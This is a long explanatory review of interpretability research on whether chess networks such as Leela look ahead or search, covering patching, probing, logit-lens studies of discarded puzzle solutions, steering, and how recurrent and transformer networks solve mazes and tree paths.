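Cruz first sorted the puzzles by where each move lands. A label such as 112 lists the landing squares in order, with a new digit for each new square. The example with the knight on g6 is a 112 puzzle, because the first two moves land on g6 and the third on h4. For five-move lines, Cruz used the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues had selected. Few longer puzzles met their conditions, so Cruz relaxed the conditions to get about 2,200 puzzles with seven-move lines.

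Patching the square where the fifth move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move in most types of five-move puzzle. The size of the drop varied widely, depending mainly on the last three moves of the line. In the table below, A, B and C stand for different squares.

| Last three moves | What happens | Effect of patching C |
|---|---|---|
| AAC | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player's next move lands elsewhere | Strong |
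| ABC | All three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
| ACC | The player captures the piece the opponent just moved | Weak |

The same ordering holds for the third move in three-move puzzles, but only partly for the seventh move, where AAC and ABC have about the same effect.

The attention head L12H12 follows a similar pattern. Jenner and colleagues found that it carries information from the third move's square to the first's. In 11223 puzzles, where the player's piece is captured twice in a row, it also carries information from the fifth move's square to the squares of the first and third. Cruz concludes that the head responds to a type of exchange wherever it occurs in the line. If so, the network would not need a separate mechanism for looking ahead to each depth. However, Cruz formed this hypothesis from the same puzzle sets that support it, and one set, 12334, does not fit.

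The effect of L12H12 also depends on the type of puzzle. In puzzles of type 112, patching its output lowered the log odds by an average of 0.73, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 33%. This was the largest effect of any head on three-move puzzles. No head had a strong effect in types 122 and 123. L12H12 matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while L12H17, in the same layer, matters more when it does not.

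Cruz's main finding is that Leela processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. Each player's turn counts as one move, so the seventh move is the player's fourth. The evidence for the seventh move is thin, though it is considerably better for the fifth. Patching the seventh move's square had a small effect in most seven-move puzzle sets. In the set where all the later moves land on new squares, a probe located the seventh move only slightly better than it did on a network with random weights. The selection of puzzles may be partly responsible. Cruz required Leela to give at least 50% probability to each of the first three moves but did not check the later ones, so some of these puzzles may continue along a line that Leela would not play.

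In 12345 puzzles, the probes also located the opponent's replies with high accuracy, although patching those squares had little direct effect in any set. The network therefore contains information about the replies, but may use it indirectly. The fourth move, which is the opponent's, was harder to decode than the player's fifth. This is a little surprising if Leela works through the line in order, because it would then need the fourth move before it could determine the fifth.

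### Two lines at once

To test for a second line, Cruz needed positions in which Leela gave two first moves a probability of at least 30% each. The next two moves on each line had to have a probability of at least 70%. The first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares, and neither line could end in an early mate. Only 609 of about four million Lichess puzzles met these and the remaining conditions. The published patching results cover four types of puzzle, with 36, 111, 49 and 71 examples.

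The altered positions made the first moves of both lines, A and B, worse. When Cruz patched the square of B's third move, the probability of A's first move often rose, and vice versa. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with a single line. They were clearest in the types of puzzle where the head L12H12 is active, and in those puzzles it appeared to carry information separately within each line.

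This is the best published evidence that Leela represents alternatives, but part of the result follows from the fact that the probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 1. Anything that lowers the score of B's first move therefore raises the probability of A's. If each move has a probability of 40% and an intervention lowers the raw score of B's move by 1, which divides its weight by *e*, the probability of A's move rises to about 54%, although nothing about line A has changed. Cruz's result therefore shows that the end of line B affects the score of B's first move, but not that the network compares the two lines before the output layer.

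The averages could also come from a network that follows only one line at a time. If Leela looked ahead along line A in half the puzzles and along line B in the other half, patching the third move of either line would still have an effect on average.

Cruz's results make it likely that Leela generates several plans, which is the first requirement in Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of search. Its output layer selects among moves in a sense, but so does that of any network that scores moves, including one that uses only heuristics. Evaluation has not been established. Leela rates a first move lower when the third move of its line no longer works, which shows that it takes into account whether a line works. Nobody has shown that it ranks two workable lines by how good the resulting positions would be. An unpublished test with two winning moves, which Jenner described to Filan, suggests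 such a ranking but covered only a few positions.

### The case for pattern recognition

In a forum essay, a user called p.b. argues that Leela recognizes patterns that span several moves rather than searching, an argument p.b. had already made in comments under Jenner's post. In this account, Leela first learns that a knight move to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, the king's escape square is covered and a rook can reach the h-file. Later it learns exceptions, such as when a black bishop on d2 can retreat to h6 and block the check. A network that relied on such patterns would need to store at h4 whether the rook can safely move there, so patching h4 would damage it just as it damages Leela.

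Jenner and colleagues define look-ahead less strictly than p.b., who means a general procedure that takes the moves the network predicts, goes through the positions they lead to and assesses each one. Human players call this calculation. It should work even on types of combination that were missing from the training data, because it builds them out of familiar single moves, whereas pattern recognition should fail on them.

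To test this, p.b. collected 193,704 composed chess problems from the website of a German problem-chess association. Composers design such problems to have surprising solutions, and the positions look unlike those in ordinary games. After removing problems with unusual rules and checking the solutions with Stockfish, p.b. kept 1,895 in which White has exactly one winning move. Of these, 1,274 were forced mates in fewer than ten moves.

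Leela's preferred first move was correct in slightly over half of the problems. The essay's argument rests on three other observations:

- Leela found the first move more often in longer mates than in shorter ones, although longer mates take more calculation.
- When it found the first move of a mate, it put White's chance of winning at only about 40% on average, whatever the length. When it missed the move, the figure was about 30%.
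- When White was far behind in material, the estimate fell close to zero even in problems where Leela chose the winning move.

A player who had calculated a forced mate would be nearly certain of winning, even when far behind in material. So Leela probably chose the right move in most of these problems without detecting the mate. The essay acknowledges that a mixture of patterns and occasional look-ahead would give the same results, but concludes that calculation cannot account for a substantial part of Leela's ability to solve puzzles.

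Jenner replied that the problems were probably so hard that Leela often got the first move right by luck, because the move looked natural for other reasons. To avoid such cases, his team had discarded puzzles that a weaker network could solve. P.b. had considered a similar filter but expected people to object that it would select positions on which transformers do badly. Jenner also thought it plausible that look-ahead contributes only a small part of Leela's strength, and that most of the network's parameters store knowledge and patterns.

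p.b. and Jenner still disagree, largely about whether there is a clear boundary between learned rules and look-ahead. p.b. argues that a network that learned a real search algorithm could discard much of its stored knowledge, and that Leela shows no sign of having discarded it. Jenner sees a continuum, in which rules become more general without turning into look-ahead at any particular step. For example, a network might learn that a bishop can block a rook's mate on h4, or on any square of the h-file, or on any file, or that a blocking piece can also rescue a trapped queen.

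Cruz's results weaken one version of the pattern account, in which Leela learns each tactical strike separately. The same head connects moves in many different positions and at different depths along a line, which suggests shared machinery. The results are weaker evidence against a version in which the patterns are general, such as "sacrifice here, then strike there". The dependence on the type of exchange and on whether the line ends in mate fits that version rather well. Cruz states that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

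They also don't answer p.b.'s point about unfamiliar combinations. Cruz found no Lichess puzzle of type 112 in which Leela's two preferred first moves both led to mate on the third move, and so constructed some. Even in fairly simple ones, Leela sometimes chose neither mate. The claim that most of Leela's strength comes from something other than calculation also stands, because Jenner largely accepts it and Cruz tested only puzzles.

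In the comments, p.b. proposed testing generalization directly by training a network to choose moves and predict forced mates, with one tactical theme left out of the mate-prediction training only. If the network looks ahead, it should still predict the omitted mates by following its own moves to the end. P.b. expected the network to fail. Jenner expected it to succeed for a narrow theme but was unsure about a broad one, such as all back-rank mates.

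### Strong play without a search program

Ruoss and colleagues trained a chess network on Stockfish's evaluations. Both its games and its puzzle-solving require less foresight than they first appear to, which makes its strength easier to explain without search.

The network runs once for every legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, and each time predicts the winning percentage Stockfish would assign after that move. A short program outside the network then compares these predictions and plays the move with the highest one. A conventional engine also compares moves outside its network, but this program does so only one move deep. In a puzzle, the network also receives the new position after each of the opponent's replies, so it can solve a long puzzle without detecting the end of the line at the start.

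Ruoss and colleagues also used Stockfish to help the network finish won games. Stockfish gives a forced mate as a number of moves, but the researchers converted all of these to a winning percentage of 100%. A mate in three therefore gets the same score as a mate in five, and the network sometimes switched between winning plans until the game was drawn. When all of the network's top five moves scored above 99%, the program played Stockfish's choice among them. This affects only positions that are already won, but the rating therefore doesn't measure the network's ability to finish a game by itself.

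The network shows that training can compress much of the *result* of a deep search into a transformer, in a form that works on new positions. It remains weaker than the version of Stockfish it learned from, solving 95.4% of the test puzzles compared with Stockfish's 99.8%. A test of smaller networks, all with the same number of parameters, gives a hint about how such networks choose moves. They solved 54.7% of puzzles with two layers, 79.5% with eight, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. A commenter on Jenner's post took the early levelling-off as a sign that such networks learn only shallow look-ahead. But extra layers could equally help a network build more complicated patterns, and four layers did worse than two, so these figures are an uncertain guide.

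### Unusual positions

If a network of this type had learned a general search procedure, it should perform reasonably well on positions unlike those in its training data. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network of the same size to predict Stockfish's best move in one pass. They first removed from the training data every position in which a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start of the game, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions arise only when a pawn reaches the far end of the board and turns into another piece.

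The network fully solved 54.7% of 1,000 puzzles of the removed kinds, compared with 58.8% of ordinary puzzles. With samples of this size, that gap is close to what chance could produce. The network did much worse on non-puzzle positions with extra pieces, where it agreed with Stockfish's first choice 30.5% of the time, compared with 56.3% in ordinary positions. On artificial boards with up to four white rooks and 15 white knights, 90.2% of its moves were legal but only 2% matched Stockfish's first choice.

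Scoring may partly explain the last result, which Mészáros and colleagues describe as a failure to adapt. With so many extra pieces, many moves probably win, and Stockfish ranks them by how quickly they give mate. The network learned from the data of Ruoss and colleagues, in which all forced mates count as equally good, so its training did little to favor the fastest.

Complete games avoid this problem. In standard chess, the network finished third in a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It finished fifth against the same opponents in Chess960, which keeps the rules but shuffles the starting positions of the back-row pieces. Against players on Lichess, its ratings in the two games were almost equal, at 1550 and 1571. The researchers suggest that Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position, while human players, like the network, rely on familiar patterns.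 The network also came last in Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing every pawn. The network's input doesn't include this new goal, so even a network that searched well would pursue the wrong one.

These results are evidence against a search procedure that works independently of what the network has learned about ordinary positions. They are compatible with look-ahead guided by learned patterns, because a network that looks ahead this way would start from worse candidate moves in an unfamiliar position.

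### What would show search in Leela

More recent work suggests that Leela's networks score candidate moves largely in parallel. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied one of these networks, BT4. They approximated its layers with a large dictionary of *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features have a recognizable meaning, such as "squares the player's bishop can reach". By removing features one at a time, the researchers traced which ones affect a given move and how these influence one another. The pathways for different candidate moves were highly parallel. Lin and colleagues note that this matches the network's design, in which the last stage scores each move from that move's own squares.

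In their main example, White can checkmate immediately by taking the h7 pawn with the queen. BT4 gives this move 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gives a pawn capture. The researchers attribute this ranking to too much weight on defense around g2. A search that looked even one move ahead and recognized checkmate would have ranked the mate first. This is only one position, but it shows that a very strong network can detect many of the relevant threats without reliably ranking moves by their consequences.

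Parallel scoring is compatible with search, since a program could evaluate several lines separately and compare only the totals. To demonstrate such a search, an experimenter has to show that each total reflects the outcome of its line. Jenner suspects that Leela sometimes compares lines, but describes an alternative that would count only as look-ahead. The network could follow one promising line and, if that line failed, fall back on a move that looked safe.

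An experiment could separate these possibilities with positions in which two lines both work. Line A would win a knight, and line B would win either a pawn or a rook, depending on a small change elsewhere on the board that doesn't alter a weaker network's preferences. The experimenter would run Leela on the version where B wins only a pawn, replacing the middle-layer activations at the square of B's third move with those from the version where B wins a rook. They would then measure, in each position separately, the raw scores of the two first moves before the network turns them into probabilities. They would also need to confirm that Leela was looking ahead along A, by patching the activations at the square of A's third move in the same position.

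If Leela searches, changing what B wins should raise the score of B's first move above A's while A's stays roughly the same, even though A still wins a knight. If Leela looks ahead only along A, the change should make no difference unless something makes A fail.

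## Chess solutions the network finds and then discards

Even if Leela looks ahead, it may not play the move its look-ahead supports. Jenner and colleagues tested only puzzles the network solves, so their results could not reveal such cases. Sandmann and colleagues studied the same network on puzzles it gets wrong. In thousands of these, the right move ranks first at some earlier layer but not in the final output.

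The abstract of the first version of *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, August 2025) presents the discarded solutions as one of several signs that the network's preferences change abruptly from layer to layer. By autumn 2026 the researchers had renamed and heavily revised the paper, which now argues that a learned preference for safe play overrides the results of look-ahead.

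### Reading a move from every layer

Leela's output stage turns the numbers stored at the 64 squares after the last layer into a probability for each legal move. The *logit lens* applies the same stage to the numbers from an earlier layer. This shows which move the network would choose if the remaining layers contributed nothing. Researchers first used the method on language models. It can work because each layer adds its results to the numbers it receives, so early and late layers tend to store information in a similar format.

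Leela needs an adapted version because of how it normalizes these lists, which means rescaling them to a standard average and spread. Most current language models normalize only the copy that a layer reads and leave the running list alone. Leela normalizes the running list itself, twice in every layer:

*h*′ = Norm(α*h* + Attention(*h*))

*h*″ = Norm(α*h*′ + FeedForward(*h*′))

Here *h* is the list of 768 numbers at a square and α is a constant of about 2.34. The feed-forward step, unlike attention, processes each square separately. The layers are numbered 0 to 14, so passing the numbers from layer 5 straight to the output stage would skip 18 normalizations.

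Sandmann and colleagues instead run the network to the end but set the attention and feed-forward outputs of all later layers to zero. The values still go through every normalization, but the later layers add no information. The researchers also remove the constants that the later normalizations would add. This choice had little effect, since keeping the constants changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

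A reading from layer 8 shows only what the output stage would produce from the numbers at that point. Later layers may use the same numbers differently, so the reading does not establish that the network had already settled on that move. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found the logit lens unreliable on several language models and proposed a trained translator for each layer. Sandmann and colleagues decided against translators because translators are trained to match the final output, and the researchers wanted to study disagreements with it.

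### How playing strength rises

To check that the readings were meaningful, the researchers entered each layer's reading in a tournament as a separate player that always played the move the reading ranked highest. Each pair of players played from 200 openings, with each player taking both colors.

| Move read after | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
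| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (the full network) | 2268 |

Strength rises quickly up to layer 5, hardly changes until about layer 11, and then climbs steeply. The last layer adds almost 600 Elo points, which means the full network would score about 97% against the reading from layer 13. Bots playing from these readings on Lichess showed the same late rise, although they played only against other bots. Some of the rise may come from the numbers getting closer to the format that the output stage takes as input, so the table doesn't measure how much chess each layer computes.

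The network's ranking of moves also changes late. In 10,000 positions from computer games, the ranking at each layer had little correlation with the final ranking until around layer 12. Language models usually approach their final answer more smoothly. However, the smooth convergence in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* comes from trained translators, which favor agreement with the output, so the two results are not fully comparable.

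In one puzzle that Leela solves, the preferred move changes several times between layers. In the solution, Black sacrifices a knight on g3, White's h-pawn takes it, and a rook gives mate on h6. The early layers favor captures, mostly with the queen. The knight sacrifice first leads at layer 6, with 27%, but at layer 9 the top move is a queen check that loses the queen, with 49%. The sacrifice leads again at layer 11, falls behind the rook move to h6 at layer 12, where the rook move has 52%, and then regains the lead, reaching 88% in the output. Sandmann and colleagues describe the rook move as a positional idea. It is also the mating move of the solution, played two moves too early, so its lead at layer 12 may be a trace of look-ahead.

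### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle *forgotten* if an earlier layer has the solution but the final output does not. They looked for such puzzles in two collections. The first is a general set of 10,000 Lichess puzzles that Ruoss and colleagues had used. The full network solves 88.6% of them, and the published figures imply that about 450 of the puzzles it fails, or roughly two-fifths, are forgotten.

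For the second collection, they applied filters like those of Jenner and colleagues to about 900,000 puzzles, but kept the ones where the correct first move ranked first at an earlier layer and not in the output. The network also had to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played, so it can finish the combination even though it doesn't choose the first move. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones under the same filters.

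In the paper's main example, Black can capture on f1 with the queen, giving check, and mate on the next turn. Leela instead retreats the queen to c8, which leaves Black losing by the equivalent of almost five pawns. The probabilities of the two moves change as follows:

| Layer | Queen takes f1 | Queen to c8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.7% | 0.0% |
| 6 | 47.9% | 0.0% |
| 11 | 60.3% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 88.3% | 0.1% |
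| 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| 14 (output) | 5.8% | 37.0% |

The winning move already ranks first after layer 0, and the next three candidates are also queen captures. At that depth the network is probably just favoring captures, so a correct top move at an early layer is poor evidence that it has worked anything out. The rise to 88% at layer 12 is more interesting because that layer contains L12H12, the attention head that Jenner and colleagues linked to look-ahead.

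Most of the forgotten puzzles in the collection of 8,648 (87.3%) involve a sacrifice, meaning that the player's material falls below its starting level at some point in the solution. The correct first move is a check in 76.9% of them and a capture in 77.9%, while the network chooses a quiet move in 68.3%. The filters favor sacrifices, so the general set gives a fairer comparison. In that set, 57% of forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of solved ones.

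In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, Leela's value output gave the player a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chose. The researchers tested this by playing each move separately and running the network on the resulting position.

This comparison shows that the network can recognize a good position once it is on the board, but not that it detected the win beforehand. In the puzzle position, it estimated the player's winning chances at only 21.6% on average, compared with 63.0% in solved puzzles. In the example, the estimate was 1.4% before the queen capture and 99.8% after it. If the network had fully worked out the win, its estimate before the move would probably have been higher. But the value output is also computed from the last layer, so whatever suppresses the winning move there might lower the estimate too.

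### Look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles

Perhaps look-ahead fails in these positions, and the earlier layers get the first move right for other reasons. To check this, Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' three main tests on the forgotten puzzles. The correct move still has some probability in the output, so an intervention that removes look-ahead should lower that probability further.

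Activation patching gave much the same pattern as in solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. Patching the third move's square had an especially large effect until about layer 11, and patching the first move's square did after that. The researchers counted look-ahead as present in a puzzle if patching the third move's square did more damage than 95% of patches to random squares. They found it in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles they could test this way.

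They then cut the one attention entry in L12H12 that links the third move's square to the first's. In 61.6% of forgotten puzzles, this had a larger effect on the correct move than cutting the head's other 4,095 entries together. In the example, the cut reduced the probability of the queen capture from 5.8% to 1.0%, a fall of 1.79 in log odds. Leela plays the wrong move either way, but the drop shows that some of the remaining support for the winning move came through this look-ahead connection.

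Probes identified the third move in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones. The researchers had to give the probe the landing square of the correct first move, since the network does not choose that move. The result therefore shows that someone who already knows how the combination starts can decode the continuation from the network. Probes on a network with random weights also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so part of the gap may come from differences between the positions.

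These tests show that the look-ahead machinery is active, but not that it is the reason the correct move ranked first. To test this, the researchers cut the same entry and read the move after layer 13. They used 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first at that layer. Cutting the entry made the correct move lose first place in 29.9% of the puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the other entries in the head. When they also cut the corresponding entry in a layer 13 head, the share rose to 44.4%.

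These percentages are lower bounds, because the information can take other paths. They apply only to puzzles in which the solution survives until layer 13, fewer than half of the collection. There is therefore good evidence that look-ahead continues to operate. The stronger claim in the paper's abstract, that the network overrides "algorithmically computed solutions", has direct support in a substantial minority of the puzzles where the researchers could test it.

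### A late preference for safe play

Sandmann and colleagues think the late layers apply a *safety prior*, a learned tendency to avoid risky moves. This makes sense in ordinary games, where giving up a queen is nearly always a mistake, but puzzles contain an unusual number of exceptions.

To measure the tendency, they used hand-written formulas from Stockfish 8, a 2016 version of the engine, that score features of a position such as king safety and threats. If *c*(*s*) is the score of a feature in position *s*, and π(*m*) is the probability that a layer's reading gives to move *m*, the layer's preference for that feature is

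Δ*c* = Σ π(*m*) [*c*(*s* after *m*) − *c*(*s*)]

summed over all legal moves. Suppose a layer gives 70% to a move that improves the player's king safety by 20 points and 30% to one that reduces it by 10. Its preference for king safety is then 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11.

In positions from ordinary computer games, the early and middle layers mostly favor moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. The late layers increasingly favor moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. This shift towards safety doesn't make it dominant, because the four preferences have similar values by the output.

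To test whether this shift causes the failures, the researchers steered the network against it. They calculated which small change to the activations after a given layer would most increase the full network's preference for a feature, and averaged this over 10,000 positions and all 64 squares. This gave a single direction *v* of length 1, which they added to the activations at every square:

*h*′ = *h* + α*Lv*

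*L* is the typical size of the activations at that layer, and α here is the steering strength, where a negative value reduces the preference. The best setting, α = −0.5 at layer 13, reduced the preference for limiting the opponent's threats. It recovered 71.7% of the puzzles in the forgotten collection, which was not used to choose the setting.

On the general set, steering raised the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4% on puzzles that were not used to choose the steering strength. With the setting fixed, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had solved. Steering with random directions of the same size improved the solve rate much less. When the researchers chose the feature, layer and strength together on random halves of the puzzles, they selected a safety-related feature in all 200 trials.

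Steering may work partly by making the network favor captures and checks, but this does not fully explain the result. In 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, the correct first move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so a crude preference for such moves would recover many of them. Sandmann and colleagues found that features closely tied to these moves tend to steer better, but three of the four safety-related features worked better than this relation predicts.

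Steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, compared with 62.4% of the forgotten ones. The late layers had no solution to discard in the first group, so part of the benefit must come from making the network favor bold moves, which are often correct in this puzzle set. Steering may also have stopped the network from discarding solutions, which would explain the higher rate for forgotten puzzles, but those puzzles may have been closer to being solved anyway.

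The location of the reversal supports the researchers' account. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still leads after layer 14's attention step, so the reversal happens in the last feed-forward step. Steering as early as layer 2 worked nearly as well as steering at layer 13. In the forgotten puzzles that early steering recovered, the middle layers changed little, and about three-quarters of the correct move's gain in log odds came in the final layer. Early steering therefore seems to work mainly by weakening the late reversal.

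The researchers do not explain how the weights implement the preference for safety. Their features are hand-made proxies that score the position after a single move, and the network may represent risk differently. They found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks but ran the look-ahead and steering tests on only one, so the cause might differ in the others. Lin and colleagues offer some independent support for the safety explanation, since they concluded that BT4 ranked the checkmate too low because it put too much weight on defense.

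### Why the training target is not to blame

Leela was trained to match the results of a search rather than to solve puzzles. If the search preferred safe moves in these positions, the network would be doing what it was trained to do. To check this, Sandmann and colleagues ran the self-play search on every forgotten puzzle, with the settings that had produced the network's training data.

On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, and that move received the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had appeared in training, the training target would have put nearly all its weight on the correct move. The researchers think the positions most likely never appeared. In that case, the network would have learned a preference for safe moves that suits its training games and carries over to rare positions where it is wrong.

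The last layer is also useful overall, since removing it to recover the forgotten solutions would lose many others. On forgotten puzzles, the reading from layer 13 matches the search better than the output does in 77.5% of cases, but the researchers had selected these puzzles because the output fails on them. On solved puzzles, the layer 13 reading is the better match in only 7.3% of cases, and its top move is correct in 76.7%.

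Leela recovers most of the forgotten solutions when it runs with its search program. It plays the correct first move in 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles when it can examine eight positions, and in 97.8% when it can examine 800. Unlike a single forward pass, the search can correct the network's first preference by running the network again on the position after the sacrifice, where the value output usually indicates a win.

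This limits what researchers can predict from finding a planning circuit. In the example, a researcher who found the active connection in L12H12 and saw the 88% at layer 12 would expect Leela to take on f1, but it retreats the queen. To predict the move, they would also need to know how the later layers weigh the result of look-ahead against everything else the network has learned. A wrong move in a puzzle also doesn't show that the network failed to look ahead.

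## Maze solvers: learned path-finding and learned shortcuts

Leela's look-ahead is hard to describe precisely, partly because nobody knows what procedure a good chess network should use. Mazes are easier in this respect because several simple algorithms solve them, and an experimenter can compare their results with a network's. Researchers have studied recurrent networks that mark the route on a picture, transformers that write the route out, a transformer that finds paths in trees, and a reinforcement-learning agent that walks to a piece of cheese. Only the cheese agent learned from reward. The others learned from finished solutions, so we would expect them to produce routes, and the interesting question is how they find them.

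### Training on small mazes and testing on large ones

In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues trained networks on 50,000 mazes of 9×9 squares. Walls take up squares too, so these mazes have only 5×5 cells to move between. The network receives a picture with the start and end marked in colour and scores each square. Squares on the shortest path should score high. An answer counts as correct only if every square is right.

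The recurrent version of the network repeats a four-layer block, using the same weights each time. It can therefore run the block more times in testing than in training, much as thinking steps give the Sokoban agent more computation. Networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of a set of 13×13 mazes, and more than 70% when run for five more iterations. In a published example, the output after four iterations shows two routes from the same endpoint. Only the correct route remains by the seventh iteration, but a few squares are wrong again at the ninth.

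Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, call this kind of deterioration *overthinking* and made two changes to prevent it. The first, *recall*, gives the block the original maze *x* at every iteration, along with the activations φ from the previous one:

φₖ = *r*(φₖ₋₁, *x*)

Without recall, the block receives only φₖ₋₁ and can't recover any detail of the maze that it has lost. For the second change, the researchers run the block for a random number of iterations, treat the result as a new starting point, and train the network to reach the solution within a random number of further iterations, up to 30 in total. The network then has to learn a step that improves any partial solution, rather than one that works only at, say, the fifth iteration.

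| Network | 13×13 mazes solved | 59×59 mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| No repeated block | 38.2% | 0% |
| Recurrent | 85.6% | 0% |
| Recurrent with recall | 99.9% | 82.7% |
| Recurrent with recall and new training | 99.9% | 97.3% |

These averages leave out the one in five networks with recall that did not reach 99% accuracy in training. The best networks needed almost 1,000 iterations for the 59×59 mazes. At 201×201, they solved 74 of 100 mazes, and 20 of the 26 failures had a single wrong pixel. Bansal and colleagues also show one solved 801×801 maze. Their text gives 20,000 iterations and a caption gives 10,000, but the stated depth of 100,004 layers fits the larger number.

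The researchers then ran networks for 50 iterations on a 13×13 maze and replaced their activations with those from a different maze. Networks with recall still nearly always solved the maze in the input, taking about 30 iterations on average after the swap. These networks evidently keep comparing the partial solution with the maze, just as the Sokoban agent keeps recomputing its plan during play.

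The gains were much smaller on chess puzzles, where the two changes raised the share solved from 78.8% to 82.7%. That may be because mazes can be solved by an unusually simple procedure, repeating one local step.

### Dead-end filling

The procedure is *dead-end filling*. It walls up open squares that have only one open neighbour, except the start and end. This turns some of their neighbours into dead ends, which it fills in the next round. Blind branches shrink from their tips back to the junction where they began, until only the route is left.

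A network could easily learn dead-end filling, because whether to fill a square depends only on its immediate neighbours. A layer that processes 3×3 patches can therefore carry out one round of filling on the whole maze at once. Larger mazes have longer blind branches and need more rounds, which would explain why the networks need more iterations to solve them. Dead-end filling deletes squares that cannot belong to any route and leaves the rest as the plan, without proposing or comparing routes.

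The dead-end-filling algorithm fails if the maze contains a loop. Every square on a loop has at least two open neighbours, so the algorithm never removes the loop from its answer. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024), Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues used this failure to test whether the best maze network of Bansal and colleagues fills dead ends. On 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with varying numbers of loops, the network and the algorithm gave identical outputs in 98.8% of cases. The network's accuracy fell rapidly as the number of loops increased, and running it beyond 30 iterations did not help.

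The agreement on wrong answers is more persuasive than the agreement on right ones. Any two competent maze solvers agree when both are right, but they are unlikely to make the same mistake unless they work in a similar way.

The network also differs from dead-end filling in how it handles the start. In all the training mazes, the start was itself a dead end. When Knutson and colleagues allowed it to have several open neighbours, which makes no difference to dead-end filling, the network's accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%. It failed more often the more neighbours the start had, and the errors ranged from one or two pixels to large missing pieces of the path. Larger mazes did not make this problem much worse. The researchers conclude that the network has learned dead-end filling only approximately. It may have come to rely on the start having a single exit.

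PI-Net, a second network from a different group, is trained in a way that encourages it to reach the same result from any starting state. It did better with the new starts, at 94%, but on large mazes or mazes with many loops, its output was often the result of dead-end filling with some segments missing.

Training on mazes with loops helps networks solve such mazes. When Knutson and colleagues trained new networks on 9×9 mazes in which each wall had a 1% chance of being removed, overall accuracy jumped. But as they removed a larger share of the walls, the networks extrapolated less well to larger mazes, and the researchers could not match their outputs to any known algorithm. The clearest case of a learned algorithm therefore comes from a network with an unusually uniform training set. *DART* (2026), a more recent training method for recurrent networks, addresses a different obstacle to learning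 procedures that extend to harder problems, the severe imbalance between valid and invalid solutions.

Knutson and colleagues also found that after 3,000 iterations, the activations for most mazes were alternating between two states, both of which gave the correct output. Bansal and colleagues had explained the networks' stability differently, thinking that the activations settle into a fixed state once the maze is solved. A program that waited for the activations to stop changing would never have stopped on those mazes.

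### Transformers that store a map

Recurrent maze networks receive the maze as a picture that shows its layout. Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, trained small transformers on mazes written as text. In this line of work, the text lists which cells connect to which, and the transformer continues it with a path, one cell at a time. To choose the next cell well, it has to combine connections scattered through the list.

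Ivanitskiy and colleagues found that a linear probe could reconstruct the entire maze from the activations at a single token. The transformer's learned token embeddings also have a spatial structure. Training has therefore produced something like a map, since a transformer that stored connections only where they appeared in the text would not have the whole maze at one token.

The probe recovers a map of which cells are connected, not a plan, and the input already contains that map in a less convenient form. Ivanitskiy and colleagues also report structured representations of valid paths, which would be closer to a plan. But the transformer may make little use of them, as with the agent directions in the Sokoban network.

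*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) addresses this problem for the map, using mazes of up to 7×7 cells. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations down into features of the kind that Lin and colleagues traced in BT4. The transformers could reason with more features active than in training. According to *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026), a later study of mazes and language models, the 2024 work showed that the transformers' maze models are causal. An experimenter can therefore change the path by changing the stored map. That is good evidence that the transformer uses a representation of the maze when it chooses a cell, but an agent that chose each step from the map by a simple rule would also respond to such edits. Researchers had to trace the computation itself to find out how a transformer gets from a map to a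 path.

### Climbing a tree from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, did this for a problem simpler than a maze. They generated 16-node trees in which each node has at most two children. The transformer receives the list of edges, a goal and the root, and has to write the path from the root to the goal, which is always a leaf (a node without children). The transformer has six layers with one attention head each and 1.2 million parameters. It trained on 150,000 trees and wrote the full path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

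A smaller tree is enough to show the method:

```
      A
     / \
    B   C
   / \   \
  D   E   F
         / \
        G   H
```

The root is A and the goal is G, so the answer is A, C, F, G. From A, the transformer has to choose between B and C, and the edges from A to B and from A to C don't show which node leads to G. It would not have to choose if it started from G, because every node has only one parent.

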